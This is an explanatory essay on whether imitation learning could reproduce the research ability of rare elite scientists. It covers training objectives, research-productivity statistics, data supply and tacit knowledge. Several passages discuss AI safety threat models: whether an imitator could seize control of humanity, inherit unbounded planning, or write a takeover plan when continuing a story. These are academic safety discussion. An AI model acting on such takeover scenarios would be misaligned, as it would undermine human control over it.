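# Can imitation learning reproduce the research ability of rare top experts?

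## What would it mean to copy the best researchers, and why has this been proposed?

Imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning, trains a computer program to act as a group of people (the demonstrators) did. Engineers record what the demonstrators did in each situation, then adjust the program until it gives high probability to the same choices. They do not score how well those choices turned out. The method is common. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that object recognition systems copy human labellers, translation systems copy translators and transcription systems copy transcribers.

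Several people who work on AI safety have proposed using imitation learning to copy careful and highly capable researchers, then running a great many copies, faster than any human thinks, on problems that humans have not solved. The proposal is attractive because a copy of a decent person should behave about as decently as the person does, which is hard to promise for a machine built to pursue a goal. But the copies might not do good research, because exceptional researchers are few, other people wrote nearly all the text that an imitator could learn from, and a program that learns to imitate its demonstrators may end up about as good as the typical demonstrator.

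### Copying and scoring

For a language model, a program that predicts text piece by piece, the demonstrations are documents. Each point in a document counts as a situation, and the next token (a word or a fragment of one) counts as the author's action. The computer scientists Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, describe a single training step: feed the network a context from the record, then nudge its parameters so that it gives more probability to what the human actually did there. Repeated over the whole record, these nudges lower a quantity called the cross-entropy:

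$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the situation (for text, everything that came before), $a_t$ is what the demonstrator did next, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that action, and $N$ is the number of recorded actions.

Under this formula, a model scores best by matching how often researchers take a step, whether or not the step is worth taking. Suppose researchers at a certain point in a project run a control experiment in 70 out of 100 cases, and nothing in the record distinguishes these cases from the other 30. The cross-entropy is lowest, at about 0.61, when the model gives the control a probability of 70%. A model that gave it 99% would score much worse, at about 1.39, although it would arguably be the better scientist.

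Reward optimisation, usually done through reinforcement learning, trains a program to raise a score rather than match demonstrations. The program acts, a person or procedure scores the outcome, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. If control experiments lead to higher scores, the probability of running one climbs towards 100%, regardless of how often the demonstrators ran them. Training can also settle on an action that no demonstrator ever took.

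A base model, which is a language model trained only on next-token prediction, is a fairly pure case of imitation, but the systems that AI companies sell are not. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents that are penalized for straying from a purely predictive "base policy". So when one of these systems does impressive research, we can't tell from the result how much imitation alone would have achieved.

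### Why a copy of a person might be safe

Cohen's 2019 post *Just Imitate Humans?* describes a very simple version of the idea. A group of people in a house with a computer look at images, videos and files and type responses. A program learns their policy, meaning the probability that they take each action in each situation. They could be happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. Cohen asked whether enough imitations of them, running much faster than people, could stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

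The later paper with Hutter gives the safety argument. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans who did would then accept human extinction. A program that did both would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, whereas training pushes the program to be hard to distinguish from one.

Cole Wyeth reaches a similar idea by starting from values. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* begins with a thought experiment in which someone scans a human brain and runs the copy at higher speed. The copy would still care about what the original cared about. Nobody can make such a scan, but a program could gradually learn a person from behaviour and other evidence until it acted as the scanned copy would. A model that faithful already contains the person's values, because those values help produce the behaviour, so nobody has to write them down separately.

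There are serious safety objections to this proposal. David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, warned that an imitator could learn human planning without its limits, for instance by inferring a planner with no bound on how far ahead it looks. A commenter under Cohen's post doubted that people stay benign once they hold unusual power, a doubt that would also apply to their copies. Wyeth himself suspects that imitation with very large neural networks is not safe by default. If the safety case does succeed, it is because the copy, in the words of Christiano's essay *Against mimicry*, "never does anything you wouldn't do", and that property also affects what research the copy can do.

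*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each weighted by how well it has fitted her choices so far. At every step, the imitator takes the few candidates with the most weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. When these candidates disagree, the minimums add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator hands the decision back to the demonstrator.

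In a toy experiment, the demonstrator picks restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, who quit if her recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million candidate models of her. Each of the 20 runs lasted 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which brought a request. The imitator needed her help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit in any run.

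The main theorem limits the probability of any event with the imitator in charge if that event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout. The limit was intended for catastrophes, but it also applies to discoveries. If the demonstrator would almost certainly not have found a certain proof in a year of work, the theorem limits the imitator's chance of finding it in that year. The result holds for this particular algorithm and assumes that the true demonstrator is on the list of candidates. For a neural network trained on internet text, it guarantees no limit on either catastrophes or discoveries. Still, the more closely the safety argument applies to a system, the more the limit on discoveries applies too.

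The same tradeoff appears in one of Cohen and Hutter's replies to critics. They address a worry, taken from the writer Gwern Branwen, that a language model might continue its own output as if it were the start of a story about a superintelligent AI. They answer that a human author could not write a plan that would really take over the world, so an imitator of that author would not write one either. By the same reasoning, if the story were about a mathematician with superhuman abilities, the imitator would not write a working proof that was beyond the human author.

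### Copies of whom?

Cohen's original plan relied on having many imitations and did not require them to be brilliant. The jobs he listed included monitoring computers and people, writing code, phishing and managing other imitations. He was pretty sure that seven billion imitations would be enough and thought that discussion might persuade him that a thousand would be.

One commenter suggested another use, which was to imitate AI safety researchers and have the imitations solve the safety problems. John Wentworth and Evan Hubinger proposed prompting language models to produce the work of top researchers. This use is much more demanding. Some unsolved research problems may be beyond competent researchers, however many work on them. In that case, the plan needs copies with elite ability, meaning ability found in at most about one in a thousand active researchers in a field.

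In Cohen's set-up, an operator can easily choose whom the program imitates. Each household has an identifier, which comes before every observation that household received. The program learns from every household's data, and an operator who wants it to act like household 2 puts "[2]" before the input. Giving a model a signal that selects part of what it learned is called conditioning. If no one chooses, Cohen would have the program pick one group at random and act like that group for a while, which avoids imitating a blend of all the groups that matches no real person.

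Without a label identifying elite researchers, and if every researcher in a field left the same amount of text, a perfect imitator would behave like an elite researcher in about one run in a thousand, and nothing would mark which run it was. Real training text is even less favourable, because most of it comes from people who do no research and its labels are patchy. The proposal therefore depends on someone being able to separate the exceptional people from a record that is mostly of others. The safety argument for the proposal did not require examining this assumption.

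Even with the right person on record, the closest imitation of an expert may not be the one that does the expert's task best. In an example from Christiano's essay, a human stacks toy blocks in three seconds in 95% of trials and knocks the pile over in the rest. A robot can also stack them, but it needs ten seconds, whereas it can fail in almost exactly the way the human does. Under many natural measures of closeness, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time, because the human never stacks slowly, even though the trainer would prefer a slow success. Something similar could happen with a model trained on a great scientist's papers if it can match the prose but not the reasoning that led to it. How much this affects real models is an empirical question that the example doesn't settle.

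### What safety might cost

Wyeth concedes that pure imitation learning "imposes a significant alignment tax", meaning that a developer gives up capability for safety. The copies he proposes can run faster as computers improve, but he expects this approach to scale worse than training a huge model on text and applying reinforcement learning to it. He guesses that the gap is more than a constant factor because human brains are rather inefficient and a faithful copy would inherit that inefficiency.

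A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* made a more specific version of this argument. An imitator has to use resources to model a person's quirks and error tendencies, the commenter argued, while a reward optimiser models people only as closely as its task requires, and chess doesn't require it to model them at all. Cohen replied that the imitator only needs to predict people in the situations they actually meet. But he agreed that an idealised reward maximiser would beat his imitator at an arbitrary task, and hoped instead that a cautious team would have more computing power than the reckless ones.

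Cohen also conceded a point that bears directly on research. He had included learning new skills from a textbook in his list of jobs for the imitations, but he removed it because the copies run faster than the people who supply the data. Those people cannot see everything the copies have seen, so the copies are in effect imitating someone with amnesia and a stack of notes. Steven Byrnes (2026) has since built a general objection around the copying of long-term learning, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*.

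Nobody in these exchanges measured the tax, so all of this is argument. The tax could be small for research, where so much of the work already exists as text, or it could affect the very abilities that set the best researchers apart.

### Three targets

"As good as the researchers it copies" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The easiest target is to match the average researcher in a field. A model has reached it when expert reviewers, without knowing who did the work, rank its work on new problems as highly as that of researchers picked at random from the field. Low cross-entropy on new papers would be weaker evidence, because most tokens in a paper are routine wording, and a model could predict those very well while failing on the few that express the paper's main idea.

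To match the best contributor in its training data, a model would have to succeed about as often per attempt as an elite researcher, on problems newer than the data and with the same time and tools. A single brilliant output is not enough evidence, because an average-level imitator might produce one among ten thousand samples. A good part of the credit would then belong to the verifier, the person or procedure that picked it out. Sounding like a famous mathematician is not evidence either. The model must also have been trained without reward optimisation, because otherwise its success would be only weak evidence about imitation.

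The highest target is work better than any contributor's. Imitation might achieve this, since a model could combine skills that no single contributor had together, or avoid the occasional slips that all of them make. To show this, the model would have to succeed more often per attempt than the best contributors, under the same conditions, on problems they seriously tried. Speed and the number of copies should be assessed separately. A thousand copies of an average researcher, working for one week, would do about nineteen years of average research.

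## How unequal is research ability, and what sets the outliers apart?

To match the best contributor in its training data, an imitator has to close the gap between a typical researcher and that person. The oldest way to measure this gap is to count papers. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka proposed an inverse-square law, in which the number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there should be about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. If the law held exactly, about 61% of authors would publish only once.

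Much larger datasets show a similar distribution. *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014) identified about 15.2 million authors in Scopus, a database of scholarly publications, who published between 1996 and 2011. Only 150,608 of them, just under 1%, published in all 16 years. The median member of this core had 94 publications and 1,536 citations, compared with one publication and three citations for everyone else. Core members wrote or co-wrote 41.7% of all the papers and 87.1% of those with more than 1,000 citations.

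Those last two figures overstate what the core did. A paper counts towards them if even one of its authors belongs to the core, and the head of a large laboratory may be listed as an author on dozens of papers written mostly by junior researchers. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The 1% of Scientific Outputs* (2014), a critical reply, highlighted the study's own suggestion that the research system "may be exploiting the work of millions of young scientists".

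The Scopus figures also allow a rough check on Lotka's law among the most prolific authors. Under the law, one author in a thousand would have about 600 papers or more. In Scopus, the most prolific tenth of the core, about one author in a thousand overall, starts at 220 papers. The gap is partly due to the 16-year window, which cuts careers short. But it also fits a general complaint in *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, that people often fit power laws such as Lotka's without carefully comparing them with lognormal curves, which sometimes fit better. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the bell curve. Power laws and lognormals are both heavily skewed, but lognormals have fewer extreme cases.

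### Skills that multiply

Lognormal curves arise when many independent factors multiply together, and William Shockley, a physicist who shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor, thought that research works this way. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, reported that some people in laboratories publish at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ far less in how fast they run a mile or speak. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, gave a typical example of such a distribution, in which more than a third of the staff had published nothing in four years. Shockley later promoted eugenics, and an ecologist finds roots of those views in the 1957 paper in the blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*.

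Shockley's explanation was that a paper has to clear a series of hurdles. The author must think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, profit from criticism, be determined enough to submit the paper, and persist with the changes a journal wants. If $p_i$ is a person's chance of clearing hurdle $i$, then

$$\text{rate of publication} \propto p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_8$$

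In this model, someone who is 50% better than average at each of the eight hurdles publishes $1.5^8 \approx 26$ times as much as the average person. Being good at all eight at once is rare, but it doesn't require a superhuman gift. One commenter on the blog post calculated that if the skills are independent and half of all researchers are above average at each, only about four in a thousand are above average at all eight.

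By the same multiplication, a model that was 90% as good as a great researcher at each of the eight hurdles would publish at 43% of that researcher's rate ($0.9^8$). A colleague who is strong where the model is weak could make up some of the loss, as other commenters noted about human teams.

The hurdles are one of several possible mechanisms. Shockley also suggested that thinking power might be lognormally distributed, because ideas combine in networks of association. In that case, the outliers would be very strong in one ability rather than fairly strong in eight. We can't tell from paper counts which explanation is right. A more basic problem is that paper counts give a forgettable paper the same weight as a landmark one.

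### Separating the person from the luck

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to measure the quality of scientists' work as well as its quantity. They followed 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and scored each paper by its citations after ten years. A physicist's highest-scoring paper was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of their papers, although the team had expected it to come at some typical point. When they shuffled the papers within each career, the shuffled careers looked just like the real ones. Frank Wilczek, for example, won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he ever published, while John Fenn published his prizewinning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire.

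The team tested whether success is luck with a model in which every physicist draws each paper's impact from one common pool, so that people differ only in how many papers they write. The model didn't fit the real data, in which physicists with the biggest hits also have other well-cited papers, to a degree that a common pool can't produce.

So the team gave each scientist a personal factor, $Q$, which stays the same for a whole career. Each new project comes with a random potential, $p$, drawn from a distribution that is the same for everyone. The paper's impact is the product:

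$$c = Q \times p$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, $\ln c = \ln Q + \ln p$. To estimate someone's $Q$, one averages the logarithm of citations over all their papers, subtracts the average of $\ln p$, and exponentiates the result. A single very highly cited paper barely changes this estimate, so a high $Q$ requires many well-cited papers.

The team then fitted lognormal curves to $Q$, to $p$ and to $N$, the number of papers a person writes. To see what the fitted numbers mean, start with a made-up case in which ability is lognormal and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. A person three standard deviations above the median, which is about one in 740 and so close to the elite level, would produce $e^3 \approx 20$ times as much as the median person. With the published variances, the same calculation gives smaller factors for the person and for the number of papers:

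| Quantity | Variance of its natural logarithm | Standard deviation | Three standard deviations up, compared with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal factor $Q$ | 0.21 | 0.46 | 4 times |
| Luck of the project $p$ | 0.93 | 0.96 | 18 times |
| Number of papers $N$ | 0.33 | 0.57 | 6 times |

Luck matters far more than the author for a single paper, since $Q$ accounts for only 0.21 of the total variance of 1.14, or about 18%. Over a career, luck averages out. Across 30 papers, the variance of average luck shrinks to about 0.03, so $Q$ accounts for roughly 87% of the variance in average log impact. A single brilliant paper is therefore weak evidence that its author is worth copying, but a long record is quite strong evidence.

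A factor of four may seem too small to call genius partly because it leaves out quantity. The fitted correlation between $Q$ and $N$ is mildly positive, about 0.34, and a physicist three standard deviations up on their product would have about 13 times the median total impact.

The other reason is that a modest edge in typical quality becomes a very large edge in the chance of an exceptional result. Only 5% of the physicists ever wrote a paper that reached 200 citations in ten years. The published parameters imply that a physicist with the median $Q$ of about 2.5 would reach that mark with one paper in 5,700. A physicist with a $Q$ of 10, three standard deviations higher, would reach it with one in 64, about 90 times as often. Writing more papers doesn't easily close this gap. The team estimates that someone with a $Q$ of 1.2 must write at least 100 papers for their best one to average 30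 citations, while someone with a $Q$ of 10 and the same output can expect a best paper with 250.

All of these figures come from a sample that leaves out people who quit physics early, so the spread among everyone who tries research could well be wider. Only about four of the 2,887 people in the sample should be at least three standard deviations above the mean, so claims about the elite level depend on the fitted curve holding where there is very little data to check it.

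The model also fits other fields reasonably well. Sinatra and colleagues found the same patterns in six other disciplines, and *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) fitted the model to careers outside science with consistent results. For 95.1% of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the $Q$ from the first half of their career matched the $Q$ from the second half, within the expected noise. But *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) disputes that a constant $Q$ is enough. It keeps the differences between people and adds streaks, periods when someone's work is better than their usual level. If that is right, the target for imitation might be a scientist's best few years rather than their average.

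### Is it ability or advantage?

All the evidence so far is based on papers and citations, which are not the same as good research. Well-known scientists get cited partly because they are well known, and papers in fashionable subfields get more citations because more people work there. Early success also brings money, students and attention, which help produce more success. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect. Several readers of the post about Shockley suggested it as an alternative to the hurdles explanation, since it would also produce a few huge careers and many small ones.

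*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) takes the objection further. Earlier studies traced how misprints spread between reference lists and concluded that authors copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. This copying brings more citations to papers that already have many, whatever their merit. The simplest model of it can't reproduce the physicists' careers, because no scientist in the model consistently writes highly cited papers. The paper argues that an upgraded version can produce scientists who appear to have a high $Q$ even though all are equally talented.

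If advantage kept accumulating, a successful scientist's citations per paper should rise from one decade to the next, but Sinatra and colleagues find that $Q$ stays flat. However, an advantage that someone has from the start, such as a place at a famous university, would also leave $Q$ flat. The team concedes that the mathematics would be the same if $Q$ reflected something other than ability, and that nobody knows how it depends on education, institution or gender. They also report that ranking physicists by $Q$ identifies Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, and that ranking by number of papers does worst. This is weaker evidence of ability than it seems, because the same reputation that attracts citations may also sway prize committees.

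Better evidence comes from measuring people before they have a reputation. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, between 1981 and 2000. Contestants solve six new problems for up to 42 points, and the average score was 16. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications, 4.3% more citations and a 0.03 percentage point higher probability of winning the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Points on the harder problems were more predictive than points on the easier ones.

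If those slopes hold up to full marks, a contestant with a perfect score would publish about twice as much as an average contestant, receive about three times as many citations, and have about five times the chance of winning a Fields Medal. The advantage is larger for rarer achievements, much as it is in the $Q$-model. Gold medallists were also fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with a doctorate from a top-ten mathematics department. That ratio depends on a handful of winners, and the Fields Medal goes only to people aged 40 or under, which favours early starters.

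In the same study, contestants from low-income countries published 34% less and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Going by the slopes above, each gap is as large as the one associated with a difference of about 13 points in the contest, which is more than the standard deviation of 11. Ability that a test can detect at 17 therefore predicts later research, but people of equal ability at that age still leave very unequal records. Choosing researchers to copy by their publications will miss some of the people most worth copying. Agarwal and Gaule take no view on how much of the teenage ability is innate and how much comes from practice.

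Contest results don't predict research success equally well in every science. In a draft paper, *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) matched medallists and other contestants from five school olympiads against the winners of 126 scientific prizes between 2010 and 2023. About one in 56 gold medallists in mathematics had won a major prize, compared with one in 862 former undergraduates of Caltech, the university with the highest rate in the comparison. But they found only one prizewinner from the chemistry olympiad and none from biology. These contests are younger than the mathematical one, which explains part of the difference. Quick problem-solving may also matter more in mathematics than in laboratory work. Even in mathematics, nearly all gold medallists had won no such prize, so something besides solving hard problems quickly must separate the outliers.

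### Persistence and choice of problem

Two of Shockley's eight hurdles concern the will to submit a paper and then keep revising it. The Scopus data partially support the importance of persistence. Authors who published in all 16 years had a median of 94 publications, against 53 for those who missed exactly one year. Such persistence is also uncommon. Only about 29% of authors who began or resumed publishing in 1997 published again in 1998, and Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% would keep going for 16 years. But among people with fewer than 50 papers in total, those who never missed a year had no more citations than those who missed one. Success could also cause persistence, since researchers who do well find it easier to get the funding that keeps them publishing.

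Skill at choosing problems is harder to isolate. The fitted correlation between $Q$ and $p$ is zero, but this doesn't support Sinatra and colleagues' conclusion that all scientists, including the best, pick their projects from the same range of potential. Someone who reliably picked problems with twice the usual potential would double the impact of all their papers, and the fitting procedure would attribute the whole gain to $Q$. $Q$ would also include the benefit of an eminent mentor, who might pass on unwritten judgement or simply provide opportunities. A citation record can therefore help identify whom to copy, but it can't show which of that person's habits an imitator must reproduce.

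## How many records of exceptional research work exist?

Once a developer has decided whom to copy, the next question is how much those people wrote down. A rough estimate needs four numbers: how many elite researchers there are ($R$), how many papers each writes in a career ($P$), how many words a paper has ($W$), and how many tokens a language model uses per word ($k$). The number of elite tokens is then

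$$T = R \times P \times W \times k$$

For $R$, one in a thousand of the 15.2 million authors whom Ioannidis and colleagues found in Scopus is about 15,000 people. Suppose each writes 200 papers. *SciLaD* (2025), a collection of about 11 million English-language scientific papers, averages roughly 6,000 tokens per paper, or about 4,500 words at 1.33 tokens per word. The total is then about 18 billion tokens.

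That is a tiny part of what a modern model trains on. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of open language models, four of which share a training corpus of 22 trillion tokens. Elite papers would make up 0.08% of a corpus that size. Other language models wrote roughly 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens, so elite papers would make up at least 0.15% of the human writing.

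All four inputs are uncertain, and the formula also counts every word of a paper as the elite author's, though papers often have many authors. The table varies one assumption at a time. The ranges are guesses, except the lower figure for researchers, which comes from the Scopus data.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range | Elite tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite researchers | 15,000 | 150 to 45,000 | 0.18 to 54 |
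| Papers per career | 200 | 100 to 400 | 9 to 36 |
| Words per paper | 4,500 | 3,000 to 9,000 | 12 to 36 |
| Tokens per word | 1.33 | 1.2 to 2 | 16 to 27 |
| Share of the text the elite author wrote | all | a fifth to all | 3.6 to 18 |

The number of elite researchers matters most by far, because it depends on who counts as an active researcher. The starting value counts everyone in the Scopus data who published at least once. If only those who published every year count, the top one in a thousand is 150 people, and their share of the corpus falls to one token in about 120,000. The upper figure of 45,000 allows for people who published before 1996 or after 2011.

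The estimate is unlikely to be far too low. *SciLaD* contains 68.7 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the K2 corpus, so elite papers would be a small share of that corpus even if elite researchers had written all of *SciLaD*. A developer with access to more journals would have more text, but most of it would come from ordinary researchers.

A small share can still be a lot of text. Someone reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need about a century to finish 18 billion tokens. That doesn't settle whether a model would learn a pattern that makes up so little of its data. A plan to copy one person, though, would have only that person's own output to draw on, which under these assumptions is about 1.2 million tokens, or 900,000 words.

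### Finished papers and work in progress

All of those tokens are in finished papers. A paper usually presents the approach that worked, in a tidier order than its author followed, and leaves out most of those that failed. An imitator meant to do research, rather than write it up, would learn more from process records, which are traces of work in progress such as notebooks, draft histories and screen recordings.

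A few famous scientists left good records of their work. Michael Faraday's laboratory diary runs from 1820 to 1862 and covers most of his career, including failures such as his search for a link between gravity and electricity. But it mainly records experiments, and shows less of his thinking between them. Charles Darwin worked out natural selection in his notebooks on how species change, two decades before he published *On the Origin of Species*. Those notebooks date mostly from 1837 to 1839, so they cover only about two years of a career of roughly fifty.

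Some mathematicians now work partly in public. In 2009 Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to work together in the comments to find a new proof of a theorem in combinatorics. The Polymath projects that grew out of this preserve guesses, mistakes and corrections by professional mathematicians, including Terence Tao. Each project covers weeks or months of work on one problem, and includes only what people chose to post. Blogs and answers on forums such as MathOverflow can span decades of someone's career, but they mostly explain things the author already understands.

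Muckatira, Geneson and colleagues (2026), in *CrowdMath*, made a dataset from a Polymath-inspired programme in which school pupils and undergraduates work on unsolved problems with mentors in an online forum. Several of the projects have led to peer-reviewed papers. The team identified each completed result, collected the chain of posts that led to it, and labelled each post's contribution. Ten years of discussions yielded 164 chains averaging 2.7 posts each, or about 440 posts in all. Nearly half the chains consist of a single post.

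Mistakes and dead ends are scarce even in this dataset. Only 16 chains contain a seriously flawed proof, and attempts that led nowhere are missing because every chain leads to a completed result. Six leading language models could pick the next post in a discussion 83–88% of the time, but they were much worse at labeling whether a post completed a proof, made partial progress, contained an error or pointed one out. The best scored 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A developer who wanted only the useful steps from raw threads would probably still have to pay experts to find them.

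The K2 Team faced the same shortage of visible reasoning, noting that web text rarely shows people planning under constraints, weighing alternatives or reasoning from evidence to a conclusion. So it had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, use documents from the corpus to write texts that do. This produced 1.1 billion documents with 3.2 trillion tokens, nearly 180 times the estimate for all elite papers. But a model trained on these texts imitates GPT-OSS-120B rather than a human researcher, and OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-120B partly by reinforcement learning. The new model may also copy GPT-OSS-120B's habits. When the team had GPT-OSS-120B write programming exercises, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", which the team had to remove.

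### What data firms buy

AI companies also pay people to produce data. Mercor, which recruits professionals for this work, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, about 80% of them in the United States, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). At that time, Mercor claimed on its website that it paid an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total. By November 2026, it was advertising an average of $90 an hour, more than $4 million a day in total, and a pool of over five million experts, whom it describes as physicians, lawyers, engineers and consultants.

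These jobs don't require elite ability. The listing for Mercor's *Expert Model Trainer* offers $50 to $140 an hour and is open to people "from various backgrounds and educational levels". gadallon's *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?* quotes listings that offered $60 to $80 an hour to biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience, and $200 an hour to physicians for answering a survey. Surge AI, which works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, is more selective and is looking for professors from top-ranking institutions to write, review and refine complex examples of reasoning. Its advertisement doesn't mention pay or how many professors it wants, and being a professor at a leading university is still a much lower bar than being one in a thousand.

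Much of this work produces grades or tests rather than demonstrations. Fortune describes contractors using detailed rubrics to grade how well an AI system writes a financial memo or a legal brief. Such grades are useful for reward optimisation, but they give an imitator nothing to copy. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models from OpenAI and other companies on tasks from 44 occupations, built from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Tests tend to be smaller the closer they come to elite research. Riemann-Bench, for example, has just 25 problems in research-level mathematics.

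Volume is not the main obstacle, though. At $90 an hour, $4 million a day buys about 44,000 hours of work. If contractors spent all of that time writing demonstrations at 500 words an hour, they would produce about 11 billion tokens a year, more than half the estimated total for all elite papers. The market could supply text on this scale, but there is much less evidence that it could get it from the best researchers.

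### Recording people at work

Recording people while they do their normal jobs could be cheaper than paying them to write demonstrations. Meta tried this with its Model Capability Initiative, which it announced to employees in April 2026. According to Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents*, the software logged keystrokes, clicks and menu navigation, and took occasional screenshots. Meta wanted models to learn routine computer use. *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Mathur, 2026) quotes the announcement, which claimed that AI models already "excel at research and technical skills like coding" but struggled with things like dropdown menus.

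Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme. They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that it would help Meta replace them. In June, Meta let them pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time. Later that month, an engineer found that people across the company could access the recordings, which reportedly included private conversations. Meta switched the programme off within hours. It was still off two months later, and Meta has said that taking part would be optional if it came back.

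It isn't clear whether the recordings were useful. According to a Business Insider report cited in NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, one Meta manager said in July that the company had not used them to train its latest models. The same month, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, reportedly told staff that the data had been more useful than expected. Both statements could be true, but neither shows whether such recordings could teach a model to do research.

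Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a proposal to record researchers at work circulated among people working on AI safety. Alignment researchers would save their document edit histories, their messages, and recordings of their screens and meetings, and would occasionally narrate their work aloud. A model could then learn from a half-written document by predicting what its author would insert or delete next, instead of producing a polished text from beginning to end. Supporters hoped that a model trained this way would be safer than one trained to win human approval, and that safety research would benefit before other fields had similar data. They also recognized that the recordings could expose private conversations or confidential results, and that constant recording might make the field look like a surveillance project.

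Little seems to have come of it. One person who was already planning such a collection warned that recording had to be extremely easy for the researchers, because very few would set it up themselves. The public *AI Alignment Research Dataset* holds 14,271 documents, such as papers, books and blog posts. It is about 472 megabytes, or perhaps 120 million tokens, and nearly all of it is finished writing. No comparable public collection of edit histories or screen recordings seems to exist.

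Some attempts to automate alignment research have started from problems with a measurable score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods and data to improve results on public safety benchmarks. They report that the best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. Developers can use such a score to make progress without first recording experts at work, at least on problems that have a good benchmark.

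### Could money fix the shortage?

A company could probably afford to record elite researchers' work. Paying 1,000 of them $1,000 an hour to narrate their work for ten hours a week, 50 weeks a year, would cost $500 million a year, about a third of what Mercor now pays its contractors. At 100 spoken words a minute, each researcher would produce about 4 million tokens a year, more than three times as many as a whole career of papers contains under the earlier assumptions. The group would produce about 4 billion tokens a year.

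The harder problem is recruiting the researchers. If there are only 150 elite researchers, the company couldn't hire 1,000 at any price. Many of the best also have secure jobs, their own laboratories and problems they would rather work on. Narrating their work would take less of their time than writing demonstrations from scratch. One rough estimate comes from Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks and has recorded himself working on a toy problem. He guessed that talking through an hour of his normal work would make it take 10–20% longer.

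Recording might also change the work, since a scientist who is recorded for a year might pursue half-formed or embarrassing ideas less freely. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) analyses nearly 5,000 recordings of people reasoning aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which they combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Its authors believe it is the largest experiment of its kind. The study shows that people can narrate a short puzzle and that language models can turn the narration into a map of the steps they tried, almost as reliably as human coders, but it didn't test whether long-term recording changes how scientists work. Even a complete recording would miss skills that people use but can't explain.

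More pay doesn't guarantee better data, either. OpenAI first trained WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, to imitate human demonstrators. Team members later said that highly competent contractors were hard to get for consistent amounts of time, and that a very small fraction of the workers often supplied most of the data. One estimated that about 60% of the team's effort went into data collection. Improving the data further took a lot of the researchers' own time, which money alone couldn't replace. The few people able to check elite demonstrators' work might be just as hard to hire as the demonstrators.

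Finally, great results are rare even among great researchers. If a company recorded 100 physicists with a $Q$ of 10 for a year and each wrote five papers, only about eight of the 500 papers would reach 200 citations. This needn't be a problem if $Q$ is constant, since the ordinary projects would then show the researchers' ability just as well. If careers have hot streaks, however, the company would also have to record these researchers during their streaks.

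## Which research skills are missing from the written record, and can they be recovered?

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, used the term tacit knowledge for skill that people use but do not, or cannot, put into words. His first example in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) is cycling. Someone can ride a bicycle perfectly well with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. They attend to the ride and rely on many small muscular movements that they couldn't list.

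Polanyi thought that science depends on skills that can't be fully put into words. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they can't use that knowledge until they have practised at the bedside. Becoming an expert at classifying insects may take years of practice. Recognising a face is also hard to put into words. The British police had a set of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among others.

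An imitator can still learn a skill that experts can't explain, if the written record contains enough traces of it. Few people can state the grammar of their native language, yet language models learned to write grammatically because the sentences they trained on follow its rules.

Asking experts to explain themselves may not help much. Polanyi observed that a skilled performance suffers when the performer attends to its details, as when a batsman looks at the bat instead of the ball. If the same is true of research, projects that ask researchers to narrate their work might disturb the skills they are meant to capture.

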